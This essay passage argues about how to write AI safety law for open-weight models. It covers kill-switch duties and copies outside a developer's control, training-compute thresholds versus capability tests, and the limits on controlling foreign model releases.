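The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, illustrates the main objection from supporters of open models. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to remain able to slow, suspend or shut them down. No developer can do this to a copy on someone else's computer, so the duty would effectively ban publishing these models if it covered such copies.

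A legislature may have good reasons for such a ban, but it should debate the ban directly. If it doesn't intend a ban, it can limit the duty to what the developer controls. The final version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, did this by applying its shutdown requirement only to models and copies under the developer's control. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability.

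The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. A law can also reasonably require the few steps still possible after publication, such as warning users and issuing a repaired version. Expensive duties, such as testing the worst version an attacker could make, should come before release, when the results can still change the decision to release the model.

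### Powerful models below the threshold

Critics of broad exemptions worry that the law will leave the most capable open models unchecked. This is only partly true of the EU, where the exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold. The objection is stronger against thresholds based only on training compute. DeepSeek-V3 was among the best open models of its time, yet it was trained with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold and about 3% of that set by California's. As training becomes more efficient, more models with dangerous capabilities will fall below any fixed threshold.

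Training compute is still a useful first filter, because developers can estimate it before training starts. A legislature could also impose the full duties on any developer whose model matched the best closed models on an agreed hacking or biology test, whatever the model cost to train. Small developers couldn't afford elaborate tests, so a public institute could run them for free. Most fine-tuned models would need only a quick check that they hadn't gained a dangerous skill.

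Foreign releases are harder to control. An American approval rule would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but a Chinese company could publish a similar one and criminals in the United States could download it. The EU can fine foreign developers that offer models in its market and keep law-abiding companies from using models that break its rules, but neither power affects a criminal who has a copy. The rules for large developers will therefore protect people from the worst releases only if the main countries that produce open models adopt similar limits.
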